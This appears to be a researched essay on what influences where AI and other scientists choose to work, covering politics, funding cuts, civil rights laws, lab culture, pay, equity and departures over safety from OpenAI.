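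Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers in America in 2019 were still there six years later, which is consistent with the China Initiative having raised departures by 75 percent. Thirteen departures in six years is about 2.3 percent a year. If that rate was already 75 percent higher than before 2018, the old rate was about 1.3 percent, and 92 of the 100 would have stayed. A sample of 100 people is too small to detect a difference of five.

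Those who stay may still do less research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran its own investigations of scientists with ties to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports that scientists who had worked with Chinese partners published less in the life sciences afterwards, and that their papers had less influence. The paper also draws on interviews with 12 scientists, nearly all senior and about half of Chinese heritage. Most said the investigations had harmed their work, and two had gone without NIH money for several years. Scientists were also reluctant to start or continue projects with China, so some of the lost output may be papers that a Chinese partner would have co-written.

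### American science since 2025

The second Trump administration's measures affected scientists of every background. *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad* (Scoles, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation cancelled about $1 billion in grants in 2025 and fired a tenth of its staff. The NIH cancelled more than $1.8 billion. By early 2026, more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science or engineering had lost or left their jobs because of cuts to the federal workforce. Courts and Congress have prevented or reversed some of the cuts.

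The administration has also sought more political control over which projects receive money, as Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) describes. Other governments saw an opportunity to recruit scientists. France's national research centre, the CNRS, opened a programme in April 2025, and the European Union followed in May. European countries and regions run about 100 more schemes. The schemes mostly advertise stable funding and academic freedom.

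Some scientists have accepted jobs in Europe. Kenneth Long, a particle physicist, joined France's CNRS in February 2026. Christine Stawitz left the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for the University of Birmingham in England after managers asked her to remove references to climate change and diversity from websites. *After Trump's reelection, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K* (Hamilton, 2026) covers three more who are leaving for Britain.

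Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist, moved from California to the University of Helsinki. She was already worried about gun violence and safety in schools when her colleagues began to lose grants. She feared for her own funding too, because her work involves climate change. Like many of the scientists who left, she had several reasons, and she probably could not say how much each one counted.

Nobody knows how many have gone. Fortune reports that there is no way to put a number on the national change, and the partial figures are hard to use:

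- More than half of American states have lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, according to a coalition that campaigns for research funding. As few as 26 departures could produce that result.
- New physics PhDs left the country in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years, according to the American Institute of Physics. This is better evidence because it counts actual moves, but many of these graduates are foreigners, and visa trouble may have sent them home.
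- Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities says that almost any university's head of research can name one or two top professors they have lost. At a large university with well over a thousand professors, that is a small number, though it may include the best.

In March 2025, Azoulay and colleagues measured a drop in young biomedical scientists' plans to stay that was much larger than any of these figures would suggest. People can change their plans faster than they can find a job abroad, sell a house and move a family, so more departures may follow. Or the plans may have recovered when courts restored some of the grants.

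The White House rejects the criticism. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Associated Press that Trump was cutting waste, paying for "real science" and making sure the United States stays ahead.

### Why AI may be less exposed

None of the departing scientists named above works at a frontier lab. Ling Haibin, who left Stony Brook University for Hangzhou, works on AI, but he too was a professor. This is only weak evidence that people at the labs are staying, because journalists writing about grant cuts naturally look for people who depend on grants.

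Funding is a better reason to expect frontier AI researchers to stay. Their labs pay for their own research, so a minister or agency can do little to punish them by cutting grants. The National Science Foundation and the NIH together cancelled about $2.8 billion in grants, less than a third of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. The 45 percent of Chinese-American academics who avoid federal grants could also join a company, where they would not need those grants and would probably be paid better.

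Emigration counts may miss some of the effect of politics on AI, because researchers who leave American universities can often find other work in the country. A machine-learning professor who loses a grant because of a political decision can often find a job at a lab in California, while a marine biologist's best remaining offer may be in Finland. If both give up their university posts, only the biologist is counted as having left the country. The university loses a teacher either way, and Waldinger's results suggest that its doctoral students will suffer.

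Companies also cannot protect people they have not hired yet. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, says in a Scientific American interview (*Geoffrey Hinton*) that revolutionary ideas typically come from graduate students in strong university groups. He believes the government is driving such students away by attacking universities and making it harder for foreigners to come. He advises young scientists who are not American citizens to be "very cautious about working in the U.S."

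Hinton openly opposes Trump, and his claim about students is a generalisation from his long career, without data to support it. The claim does fit his own field, where students did much of the work that made him famous. It also fits the visa evidence, since the American rules are hardest on people at the start of their careers.

### Hinton's own move

Hinton, an English computer scientist, had left the United States himself. In the mid-1980s he worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and disliked President Ronald Reagan's foreign policy. *Canada, an Early A.I. Hub, Fights to Stay Relevant* (2024) mentions in particular the mining of harbours in Nicaragua. It also troubled him that the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research. Military work still causes disputes at AI labs.

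Toronto Life adds that Hinton and his wife, Ros, were planning to adopt a boy and a girl from South America and did not want to raise them in a country involved in a bloody Latin American conflict. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which backs unorthodox ideas, then offered him academic freedom and a decent salary, and he moved to Toronto in 1987.

Hinton's own account is less dramatic. He told Global News that he came to Canada because "I like the society here" and because the country has "very good funding for basic research". He has also said, in the University of Toronto's *In his words*, that Canada has less research money than the United States but uses it wisely.

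Politics, family, military funding and a good offer all gave Hinton reasons to move, so we cannot tell which was decisive. Without CIFAR's offer, he might have stayed in Pittsburgh for another few years despite disliking Reagan. He was not leaving a hostile department either. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, he recalled that Allen Newell, a leading AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, thought neural networks were nonsense but was glad to have one person there working on them.

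The benefit to Toronto took more than twenty years to appear. When Hinton joined CIFAR, most people doubted neural networks would ever work (Do, 2025, *Reach 2025*). In 2009 two of his students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that neural networks could beat the existing technology in part of a speech recognition system. In 2012 two others, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet with Hinton's help. It recognised objects in photographs so well that much of the field switched to neural networks.

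By 2018, Toronto and Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio works, were among the fastest-growing AI centres in the world, according to *Canada's AI explosion* (McBride, Mouallem and Semeniuk, 2018). Hinton's presence had also drawn other technology leaders to Toronto, Global News reports. In 1984, no government could have foreseen this as a risk of a Central American policy.

Hinton's case is a poor guide to what will happen when the next scientist leaves over politics. People tell this story because he turned out to be right about neural networks and won a Nobel Prize. Other researchers presumably left America in the same years for similar reasons, and no one noticed a difference. Many more must have shared his opinion of Reagan and stayed. Hinton might also have done the same work, with equally good students, had he stayed in Pittsburgh.

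Toronto did not keep all the talent it gained. Hinton worked half time for Google from 2013 to 2023. Sutskever moved to California and helped found OpenAI, and much of Canada's AI talent has gone abroad since. Hinton's students did not necessarily share his reasons for moving to Toronto, and some of the most attractive jobs in the field were in the United States, which he had left.

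## Civil rights and personal freedoms

No study seems to have isolated the effect of civil rights on where AI researchers work. In the 2019 survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, 66 percent of respondents said political climate would matter in a move, but they could have meant abortion law, press freedom or a president they disliked. Countries with strong civil rights also tend to be rich and have good universities, so comparing countries can't easily show which of these attracts people.

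American states are easier to compare than countries because they share a currency and a visa system, but their laws on abortion and sexual orientation differ widely and have changed on known dates. The best evidence therefore comes from American students, inventors and ordinary residents. It is only an indirect guide to how an AI researcher would choose between London and Abu Dhabi.

### Where science students would not live

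*We Asked Where America's Future Scientists Would Want to Live* (Scheitle, Corcoran and Remsburg, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 graduate students. Almost all were doctoral students at the 60 top-ranked American programmes in physics, chemistry, biology, psychology or sociology. The three sociologists asked which states the students would prefer to live in after graduating and which they would be unwilling to live in. They then used statistical analysis to sort the answers into five groups.

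| Examples | Would prefer it | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Massachusetts, anywhere outside the US | 35–50% | 5–10% |
| Colorado, Illinois, Maryland | 20–30% | 7–15% |
| Minnesota, Delaware, Virginia | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Florida, Montana, Utah | 5–10% | about 30–40% |
| Alabama, Kansas, Oklahoma | almost none | 40–60% |

About 10 percent of students preferred Texas, but 37 percent were unwilling to live there, compared with 10 to 20 percent for other states with similar support. Florida, Georgia and Ohio also had more refusals than expected. Scheitle and colleagues think these states' hostility to universities may be the reason, but say their data can't confirm it. They don't name any law on abortion or LGBT people.

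Abortion law alone would be a poor explanation. Kansas is in the least popular group, yet *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?* (Dench, Lifchez and colleagues, 2025) classes it among the states that protect abortion. Ohio's voters added abortion rights to the state constitution 16 months before the survey. Students may be reacting to a state's general reputation, or may know more about some states, such as Texas, than about others, such as Delaware.

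The survey did not include computer science students. Even if they feel the same way, the results would matter little to the leading American labs, which are mostly in California, the respondents' favourite state. The results would matter more to a lab that wanted to open a large research office in Texas.

How far scientists act on such feelings probably depends on how many offers they have. In *Factors influencing underrepresented geoscientists’ decisions to accept or decline faculty job offers*, ten of 19 participants brought up state politics, always as a drawback of conservative states. For some it was a dealbreaker, while others were willing to try living there. But participants generally felt they couldn't be picky about geography, and a researcher with offers from three frontier labs is much less constrained.

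Legal protections matter more to people the law affects directly. *The challenges of transgender and nonbinary graduate students in chemistry* reports that most participants looked up state and local policies before applying anywhere. One of them, Jack, had an offer in a state that was considering a bill to limit trans people's use of public toilets. The bill failed a week before he was due to start.

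### Discrimination law and inventors

Richard Florida popularized the idea that creative people seek out tolerant places, and economists have used patent records to test it. Politicians adopted the idea before there was much evidence for it. Vakili and Zhang mention in *High on Creativity* that the mayor of Denver bought copies of Florida's book for senior staff.

In *Employment Nondiscrimination Acts and Corporate Innovation*, Gao and Zhang studied state laws against job discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity. They compared companies headquartered in states that passed such laws with companies elsewhere, using nearly all listed American companies that filed patents between 1976 and 2008. After a law passed, companies in the state had 8 percent more patents and 11 percent more patent citations than the others, according to Gao and Zhang's summary, *Non-Discrimination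 Laws Make U.S. States More Innovative* (2016). The gains came mostly from companies without their own non-discrimination policy, as one would expect if the law caused them.

The main threat to this result is that states pass such laws when they are already changing in other ways, such as by attracting young graduates. Gao and Zhang therefore also compared companies just across a state border from each other, where economic conditions are similar, and still found an increase. However, if inventors move between these companies, the comparison counts both one company's gain and the other's loss, so it overstates how much the law added to American invention as a whole.

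Gao and Zhang's most relevant evidence on where people settle comes from the addresses of more than 600,000 inventors. Within three years of a new law, many inventors moved into the state and some moved out. Those who left went mainly to states without such a law, and those who arrived produced about 30 percent more patents than those who left. Gao and Zhang infer that the arrivals supported LGBT rights and the leavers opposed them, but they did not ask the inventors. Some may have left for cheaper housing, which may have been easier to find in states without the law.

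Vakili and Zhang studied three other kinds of law between 1994 and 2006. Six states and Washington, D.C. recognised same-sex civil unions or domestic partnerships, 11 states legalised medical marijuana, and 34 passed new abortion restrictions. For each, they estimated this equation:

ln(patents + 1) = state and year effects + β·law + controls + error

β measures how much patenting changed in states that passed the law, relative to states that didn't at that time. The controls include population, education, research spending and the party in power. Civil unions raised patenting by 6 percent and medical marijuana by 7 percent, while each additional abortion restriction lowered it by about 1 percent. For an average state, 1 percent is about 21 patents a year.

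Medical marijuana laws seem to have increased invention as much as civil union laws did, which is suspicious. Perhaps the states that passed these laws were doing well mainly for other reasons, such as the growth of internet companies. Vakili and Zhang found no upward trend before the two liberal laws. When they assigned the laws random false dates, they got a significant effect only 4 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. These checks make an existing trend unlikely, but can't rule out something else that began at about the same time. The estimates are also sensitive to the method, since an earlier draft by Vakili and Zhang, *High on Innovation*, put the effect of the liberal laws at 10 to 16 percent.

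Even if the increase in patents is real, it did not come from attracting inventors. On average, states that passed any of the three kinds of law lost slightly more top inventors than they gained, though the estimates are imprecise. Tax records for the whole population and counts of graduates did not support Florida's theory either. Instead, inventors already in the state formed 24 percent more new collaborations after the liberal laws passed. Tolerant laws may therefore affect whom people work with more than where they live.

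The two studies' findings on moves may differ because they cover different laws. Unlike a medical marijuana law, a ban on discrimination protects a gay employee's job. Vakili and Zhang could also detect a move only if an inventor had more than one patent, which limited them to roughly the most productive 15 percent of inventors. Frontier AI researchers resemble that group more than they resemble the average inventor, so I give the group's lack of movement somewhat more weight here.

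### After the federal right to abortion ended

In June 2022 the Supreme Court's ruling in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health ended the federal right to abortion, and 13 states soon had near-total bans. Dench and colleagues used the Postal Service's change-of-address records to see whether people left those states, comparing them with 25 states that protected abortion. They gave more weight to protecting states whose earlier trends matched those of the ban states, and to earlier quarters when migration from the protecting states was most like it was after the ruling.

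Over the following year, the bans reduced a state's population by 4.3 residents per 10,000 each quarter, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 7.9. That is fewer than two people per 1,000 each year. The effect was larger for people living alone than for families, and it grew during the year. If the latest quarter's rate lasted for five years, a ban would reduce a state's population by about 1 percent.

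The main reason to doubt the study's finding is the pandemic, when many Americans moved south. Departures from the ban states began rising in early 2021, more than a year before the ruling, and some of the later losses may be the end of that pandemic-era migration. Two organisations that support abortion rights paid for the study. The Census Bureau's household survey, by contrast, shows no general rise in departures from ban states. After the ruling, college graduates and women of childbearing age shifted modestly towards states without bans, but affluent people shifted the other way. Frontier AI researchers are highly educated and affluent, so it is hard to say which pattern they would follow.

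These effects are far smaller than people's stated intentions would suggest. Dench and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 62 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they probably or definitely would not live in a state that banned abortion. Many of them already lived in states without a ban and had no plans to move to one with a ban, so they could say this without giving anything up. *Abortion Rights* reports that 82 percent of American academic scientists called abortion a very or extremely important issue for their vote in 2022, but nobody seems to have measured how many of them changed jobs over it.

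People seem to respond more when they have to choose a new place anyway. *In the Wake of Dobbs* (2025) finds that abortion bans reduced the share of high-achieving women applying to a college in a ban state by 2.7 percentage points. Because it compares women with similar men, who faced the same fees, the result is unlikely to reflect changes in the colleges themselves. If the bans also put off some men, the true effect on women is larger.

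*Impact of Conservative Policies on Resident Physician Recruitment to Southern States* reports that medical students' applications to residency programs fell by 4.2 percent in states with abortion bans and by 0.6 percent in states where abortion was legal. Doctors can be prosecuted under these bans, which therefore affect their work as well as their private lives. AI researchers would probably respond less, because the bans don't affect their work, but new PhDs also have to choose where to live, and many are of an age to have children.

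### People who prefer conservative places

Some people want to live under more conservative laws, or at least among more conservative neighbours. The departing inventors Gao and Zhang studied may have been among them. Art & Science Group's *For college students, a school’s state politics can matter* reports that conservative and liberal students reject colleges over state politics at similar rates, and that conservatives often do so because a state is "too Democratic". California and New York are among the five states that college applicants rule out most often, along with Alabama, Florida and Texas.

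Restrictive laws still seem to put off more people than they attract. In a survey by the University of Houston (2023), most respondents of every political orientation said new limits on abortion or LGBT rights would either make them less willing to move to a state or make no difference. This is compatible with the students' answers, since a conservative may dislike California and also not want to live under an abortion ban.

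Nobody seems to know how many frontier AI researchers are conservative. Conservative researchers have few alternatives to San Francisco, and high pay may persuade them to put up with its politics, just as it may persuade liberals to work in Abu Dhabi. A devout Muslim researcher might find Abu Dhabi a better place to bring up children.

### The dispute over Abu Dhabi

In December 2022, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), a leading meeting on how computers handle language, took place in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates. ACL's announcement, *EMNLP 2022 will be held December 7-11 in Abu Dhabi*, offered online participation as well. Some researchers objected to the location because of the country's treatment of LGBT people.

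The conference published *LGBTQ+ Visitor Considerations*, written mainly by a gay Arab-American academic who had lived in the Emirates with his partner for almost ten years and said they both loved it. He wrote that the country has no federal laws specifically about LGBT people, and that the authorities almost never enforce the local prohibitions because they respect privacy. But a man who "disguises as a woman", or who enters a place reserved for women, can face up to a year in prison, and border officials may refuse entry to trans people whose appearance does not match their passport. He advised trans people without updated documents to attend online, which he called "grossly unfair".

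A harsher account, Climate Home News' *Fearing repression in Dubai, non-binary people stay away from Cop28*, describes being gay as effectively criminalised in the Emirates and reports that officials have detained and deported trans and non-binary visitors. Some non-binary campaigners skipped the 2023 UN climate summit in Dubai, although going would have helped their careers.

Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation with about 870 members, refused to approve EMNLP's safety measures. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) say in *Queer In AI* that the conference's organisers had involved the group "predatorily" to get its approval, and that the group did not want to speak for the entire queer community. Queer in AI had held events at EMNLP in 2020 and 2021, but lists none for 2022. The paper also says that unsafe laws and exclusionary visa processes at conference locations continue to limit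 queer researchers' participation.

Conference attendance is weak evidence of where researchers would settle. They lose little by missing a conference, especially one they can also attend online, so they may refuse a trip over a principle that they would set aside for a very good job. But a law that someone can ignore on a five-day visit may be intolerable to live under for years. The gay academic who wrote the advice was happy in Abu Dhabi, but people who found life there unbearable would have left or never come.

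### What the Gulf states and Singapore offer

The Gulf states have recruited some well-known AI researchers despite these objections. Abu Dhabi founded an AI university, MBZUAI, and hired Eric Xing from Carnegie Mellon University to run it. Xing was also one of EMNLP's two local hosts. In Saudi Arabia, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology hired Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, in 2021. These hires show that pay, research money and senior posts can outweigh objections to local laws for some researchers, but not how many others turned down similar offers.

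Saudi Arabia also punishes speech severely. In 2022 a court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a Saudi doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for tweets about the treatment of women. Courts later reduced the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. A speaker from Data for Black Lives, an American activist group, withdrew from a summit in the kingdom because of the case. Such punishments probably matter most to Saudi citizens abroad, who risk arrest when they visit their families. A foreign professor can usually leave, though a woman might hesitate to settle in a country where Saudi women still need a male guardian's consent to marry.

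Singapore restricts personal freedoms less than the Gulf states do, but more than most Western countries do. It requires a police permit for most public protests. In 2022 it repealed its law against sex between men, but changed its constitution to protect its ban on same-sex marriage from court challenges.

Singapore's two leading universities have risen into the top 20 for AI research despite these limits, while Oxford and ETH Zurich have dropped out of the Carnegie Endowment's list of top institutions. Strong civil rights evidently don't guarantee a university a place near the top, and a country can do well without some of them. But the rankings count authors at each institution, not people who declined to go there, so Singapore might have risen faster with freer speech and same-sex marriage.

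How researchers judge a country's laws also depends on where they would otherwise live. A researcher moving to Singapore would give up some freedoms if they came from Stockholm but gain some if they came from Beijing. China's example suggests that rights may affect recruitment more than retention. Most Chinese AI researchers stay in the country despite its political restrictions, but it attracts very few foreigners. Language and family could also explain much of this difference.

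### A price or a refusal

Some people, including Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, believe that talent depends on rights. Cook told Congress in 2013 that protecting gay and transgender employees was good for creativity as well as a matter of basic dignity. If this view is right, a government that restricts rights will lose researchers whatever it pays them. The other view is that higher pay, safe streets or better schools can outweigh rights. The advice to EMNLP visitors, for example, listed Abu Dhabi's low crime rate among the city's attractions.

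How much a country's laws on personal freedoms affect a researcher's choice of job depends on the person. A straight man who dislikes a country's laws on homosexuality may accept a job there for enough money. A trans woman whose passport lists her as male may be unable to enter the country at all, whatever the salary. Rich researchers can use their money to get around some restrictions, for instance by flying to another state for an abortion, but that doesn't help in a medical emergency.

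Headcounts alone can't show which of these cases applies. For example, suppose two hypothetical places, A and B, would split researchers evenly if not for A's laws, and the logit model puts a weight of 1 on pay. If everyone slightly dislikes A's laws, reducing the utility of living there by 0.1 units, A's share falls to 47.5 percent. It falls by the same amount if 5 percent of researchers refuse to live in A and the rest don't mind its laws. Raising pay in A by about 11 percent restores the even split in either case, but in the second case all the extra recruits come from the other 95 percent.

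## What moves between labs show about lab culture

Moves between labs in the same city are some of the best evidence on whether researchers care about a lab's character, because the laws, visa rules and politics stay the same. But a new job nearly always changes a researcher's pay and shares.

Lab culture includes the lab's mission and whether staff believe in it, how freely they can publish, and whether they trust its leaders to keep promises. Staff also care how much delay the lab will accept to make a model safer. Culture also includes the lab's political positions, above all on what the military may do with its models.

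### What scientists give up to publish

Economists have put a price on freedom to publish, though for biologists and not for AI researchers. The difficulty is that the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so salary records can hide the price. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, solved this by comparing the different job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received. An invented example shows why it matters:

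| | Offer with publishing | Offer without | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star biologist | $130,000 | $150,000 | Publishing |
| Average biologist | $90,000 | $105,000 | No publishing |

Someone who sees only the accepted jobs would conclude that companies pay $25,000 more when they allow publishing. In fact both biologists had to give up about 14 percent of their pay for it. Stern's method amounts to estimating this equation:

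ln(salary offered) = person effect + γ·publishing + error

The person effect accounts for why every employer offers some scientists more than others, and γ is the difference in pay when an offer allows open science. Stern found that γ was negative, meaning that offers allowing open science paid less, even among employers other than universities. This result depends on including the person effect.

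The discount reflects more than a taste for publishing. A published paper shows other employers how good its author is, so some of the biologists may have accepted lower pay at first to earn more later. Companies that allow publishing may also have better colleagues or equipment, and part of the appeal of those would show up in the equation as a taste for publishing.

Google DeepMind is a partial test of what happens when a lab withdraws the freedom to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and begun holding back some work on generative AI for six months. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second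 quarter of 2023, but only two for each one who left by the third quarter of 2026.

The founder of Zeki links the decline to the publication rules, but where people went gives reason to doubt this. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are also secretive, so hardly anyone would move there to publish more.

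Stern's result may reconcile the two. A scientist who had accepted lower pay at DeepMind in return for open research no longer had a reason to once the rules changed, and might then take the best offer from any lab, even a secretive one. But much else changed at DeepMind in those years. Current and former staff told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

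### Which labs gain and keep staff

AI workers were already concentrating in fewer companies before the ChatGPT boom, though not always the same ones. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of companies received 56 percent of AI moves in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. In the United States, a company with ten times another's past AI hires attracted about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about nine times as many for other kinds of work.

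Li and colleagues also ranked companies by how many people moved to them, giving more weight to moves from other highly ranked companies. In an average year, 27 percent of the American companies in the top tenth for AI dropped out of it, compared with under 10 percent for other work. A high rank seems easier to lose in AI, though some of the difference may be chance, because fewer people move between AI jobs and a few moves can change a company's rank. The researchers define AI jobs so broadly that Walmart and General Motors are among the ten highest-ranked American companies, so the study describes the wider market from which frontier labs recruit.

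Figures on the labs themselves come from Zeki and from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers with its own software. SignalFire invests in start-ups, so it has some interest in finding that a start-up beats Google at retention. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes SignalFire's retention figure as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the same lab two years later.

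| Lab | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

Anthropic leads on every measure, but its lead over DeepMind in retention means little. Anthropic was new in 2021, and if it hired 200 people in the period, chance alone could move its 80 percent retention rate by more than five points either way.

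The number of hires per departure partly reflects growth, since a lab that is doubling in size hires many people however many leave. The effect of growth can be removed:

hires per departure = 1 + (growth rate / departure rate)

This gives about 7 departures for every 100 people on staff at the start of the year at Anthropic, and about 21 at OpenAI. The estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025. Still, if OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic and lost the same share of its staff as it actually did, its ratio would have been 8.4, so most of the gap comes from people leaving Anthropic less often.

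SignalFire's most quoted finding is that engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic eight times as often as in the other direction, and that for DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire's researchers told readers to expect some of this imbalance, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". Zeki's data allow a rough estimate of how much. If everyone who left a lab chose the next job at random from all the vacancies, the ratio of moves from OpenAI to Anthropic to moves the other way would be 22 divided by 5.7, or about 4 to 1. The actual ratio was twice that, so people leaving OpenAI seem to have preferred Anthropic by more than its vacancies and low departure rate can explain, perhaps because of its values, its shares or its prospects.

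### Non-compete clauses

Such moves are possible partly because California has refused since 1872 to enforce nearly all non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a rival for some time after leaving. A researcher can therefore resign from OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on the Monday. Trade secrets remain protected, however. For example, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, for allegedly using internal codenames to get confidential information out of people it was recruiting.

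English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs, and clauses of six to twelve months are common in senior jobs. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had bound some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year. Someone who spent a year on leave at full pay would return to find that several generations of models had come out.

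DeepMind's 78 percent retention may therefore be partly due to its contracts. Retention figures count unhappy researchers in London who stay because they can't start at a rival for a year, just as they count researchers who want to leave but lack a visa. Fortune (2025) also mentions strict non-competes as one way Anthropic's rivals try to keep people. Comparing DeepMind's London staff with its Californian staff, who do similar work for the same leaders, would show how much the clauses matter, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

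### Meta's offers and who refused them

The largest test of pay against culture began in June 2025, when reports appeared that Mark Zuckerberg was offering researchers at rival labs $100 million to join Meta. At least seven people from OpenAI accepted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said far fewer had left his company and that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). Amodei refused to match the offers. Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and does not negotiate, and he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times more than an equally good colleague.

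Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up of about 50 people founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, seemed an even clearer case. NDTV's *No One From Team Accepted Meta's Big Offer* reports that Meta offered some of the start-up's researchers between $200 million and $1 billion, and that all of them refused. If researchers there earned $10 million a year and Meta offered them $250 million, the simple choice model with a weight of 1 on pay predicts that 96 percent would accept.

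The refusals did not last. Andrew Tulloch, one of the founders, turned down a package that included bonuses worth a reported $1.5 billion but joined Meta a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta had hired five of the start-up's founding members by April 2026. Others returned to OpenAI. Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, said being a founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job.

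Tulloch's career shows the risk of inferring a researcher's values from a single decision. Almost a decade earlier, he had turned down OpenAI and stayed at Facebook (now Meta) for the money, according to OpenAI's Greg Brockman, whose account Siegler retells. Tulloch later joined OpenAI, left to help found a start-up, refused a fortune from Meta and then went to Meta. The pay, his current employer's prospects and his own savings were different each time, and his tastes may hardly have changed.

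Axios reports that several of the prized recruits Meta attracted with money soon left, some of them for OpenAI. A very large payment may make leaving easier, because someone who already has $100 million can afford to choose the next job for reasons other than pay.

The executives' explanations deserve some scepticism, because a chief executive who has just lost some staff and kept others has an incentive to describe those who stayed as the best, or as the true believers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that none of its "best people" had accepted Meta's offers. Meta later hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had both worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

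### Shares also reward people who stay

Amodei attributed Anthropic's success in keeping employees to their belief in its mission. But many of them also owned part of a company whose value was rising extremely fast. In August 2025, when Burleigh reported the refusals, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. A year later, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), it was aiming for a share sale at a valuation of $2 trillion.

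That is an increase of about 32 times. An employee with shares worth $3.1 million in the summer of 2025 would have $100 million at the new price, as much as Meta was offering, without changing jobs. The true figure is lower because Anthropic has issued new shares to investors since then, and the sale might not reach its target. Nobody could have been sure in 2025 that the shares would rise so much, but people who build frontier models tend to believe the models will be worth a lot, so they didn't need to be selfless to refuse Zuckerberg.

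Shares also affect retention because technology companies usually hand them over gradually, often over four years, and an employee who resigns loses the rest. The faster the share price rises, the more money an employee gives up by leaving. Meta's shares have long traded on the stock exchange, so its staff can sell each batch as it arrives and then leave. Two labs could therefore have very different retention rates even if their staff held the same values.

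Equity probably doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's value also rose greatly between 2021 and 2025, yet a third of its recruits left within two years. They may have trusted its leaders less, or had more offers. It would help to know whether people tend to leave just after shares vest, or after their first chance to sell. If Anthropic's departures stay low once its staff can sell their shares, the case that shared values keep them there will be much stronger.

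Amodei has become less confident about his recruits' motives. A source told Axios that he worried about new people coming for the money. Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interviewer asked one applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. A candidate who answered honestly that they would be unhappy wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

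Asking candidates about a lab's mission has the usual weakness of stated preferences, because they can easily say the right thing. Some pay thousands of dollars to prepare for interviews at top AI companies, and a good coach would presumably mention the mission. The question may still filter candidates, since people who find it absurd can apply elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* indicates how seriously the company takes culture. When a lab puts this much effort into choosing believers, its staff's beliefs reflect both the lab's hiring and the researchers' own choice of where to work.

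### Leaving over safety

A group of OpenAI's staff left together to found Anthropic. Eastern Eye reports that Amodei chose to build a new company around his own ideas about safety and governance instead of trying to change OpenAI from within. This is stronger evidence that culture matters than a refusal to move, because in 2021 the founders gave up posts at a leading lab for a company with no product. They have since become extremely rich, which they could hardly have counted on, although start-up founders usually hope for it. Amodei has pledged to give away 80 percent of his wealth.

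A second group left OpenAI in 2024. In July 2023 the company had created a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how humans could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI then had. Fortune (2024) reported that both men left in May 2024. Two other safety-minded employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had left earlier that year. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

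Leike's complaint concerned both the lab's culture and the practical conditions of his work. Researchers need computing power to do their work, whatever the lab's values. The shortage mattered more because OpenAI had publicly promised computing power, which made it a question of trust as well. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he could do similar research without leaving the Bay Area.

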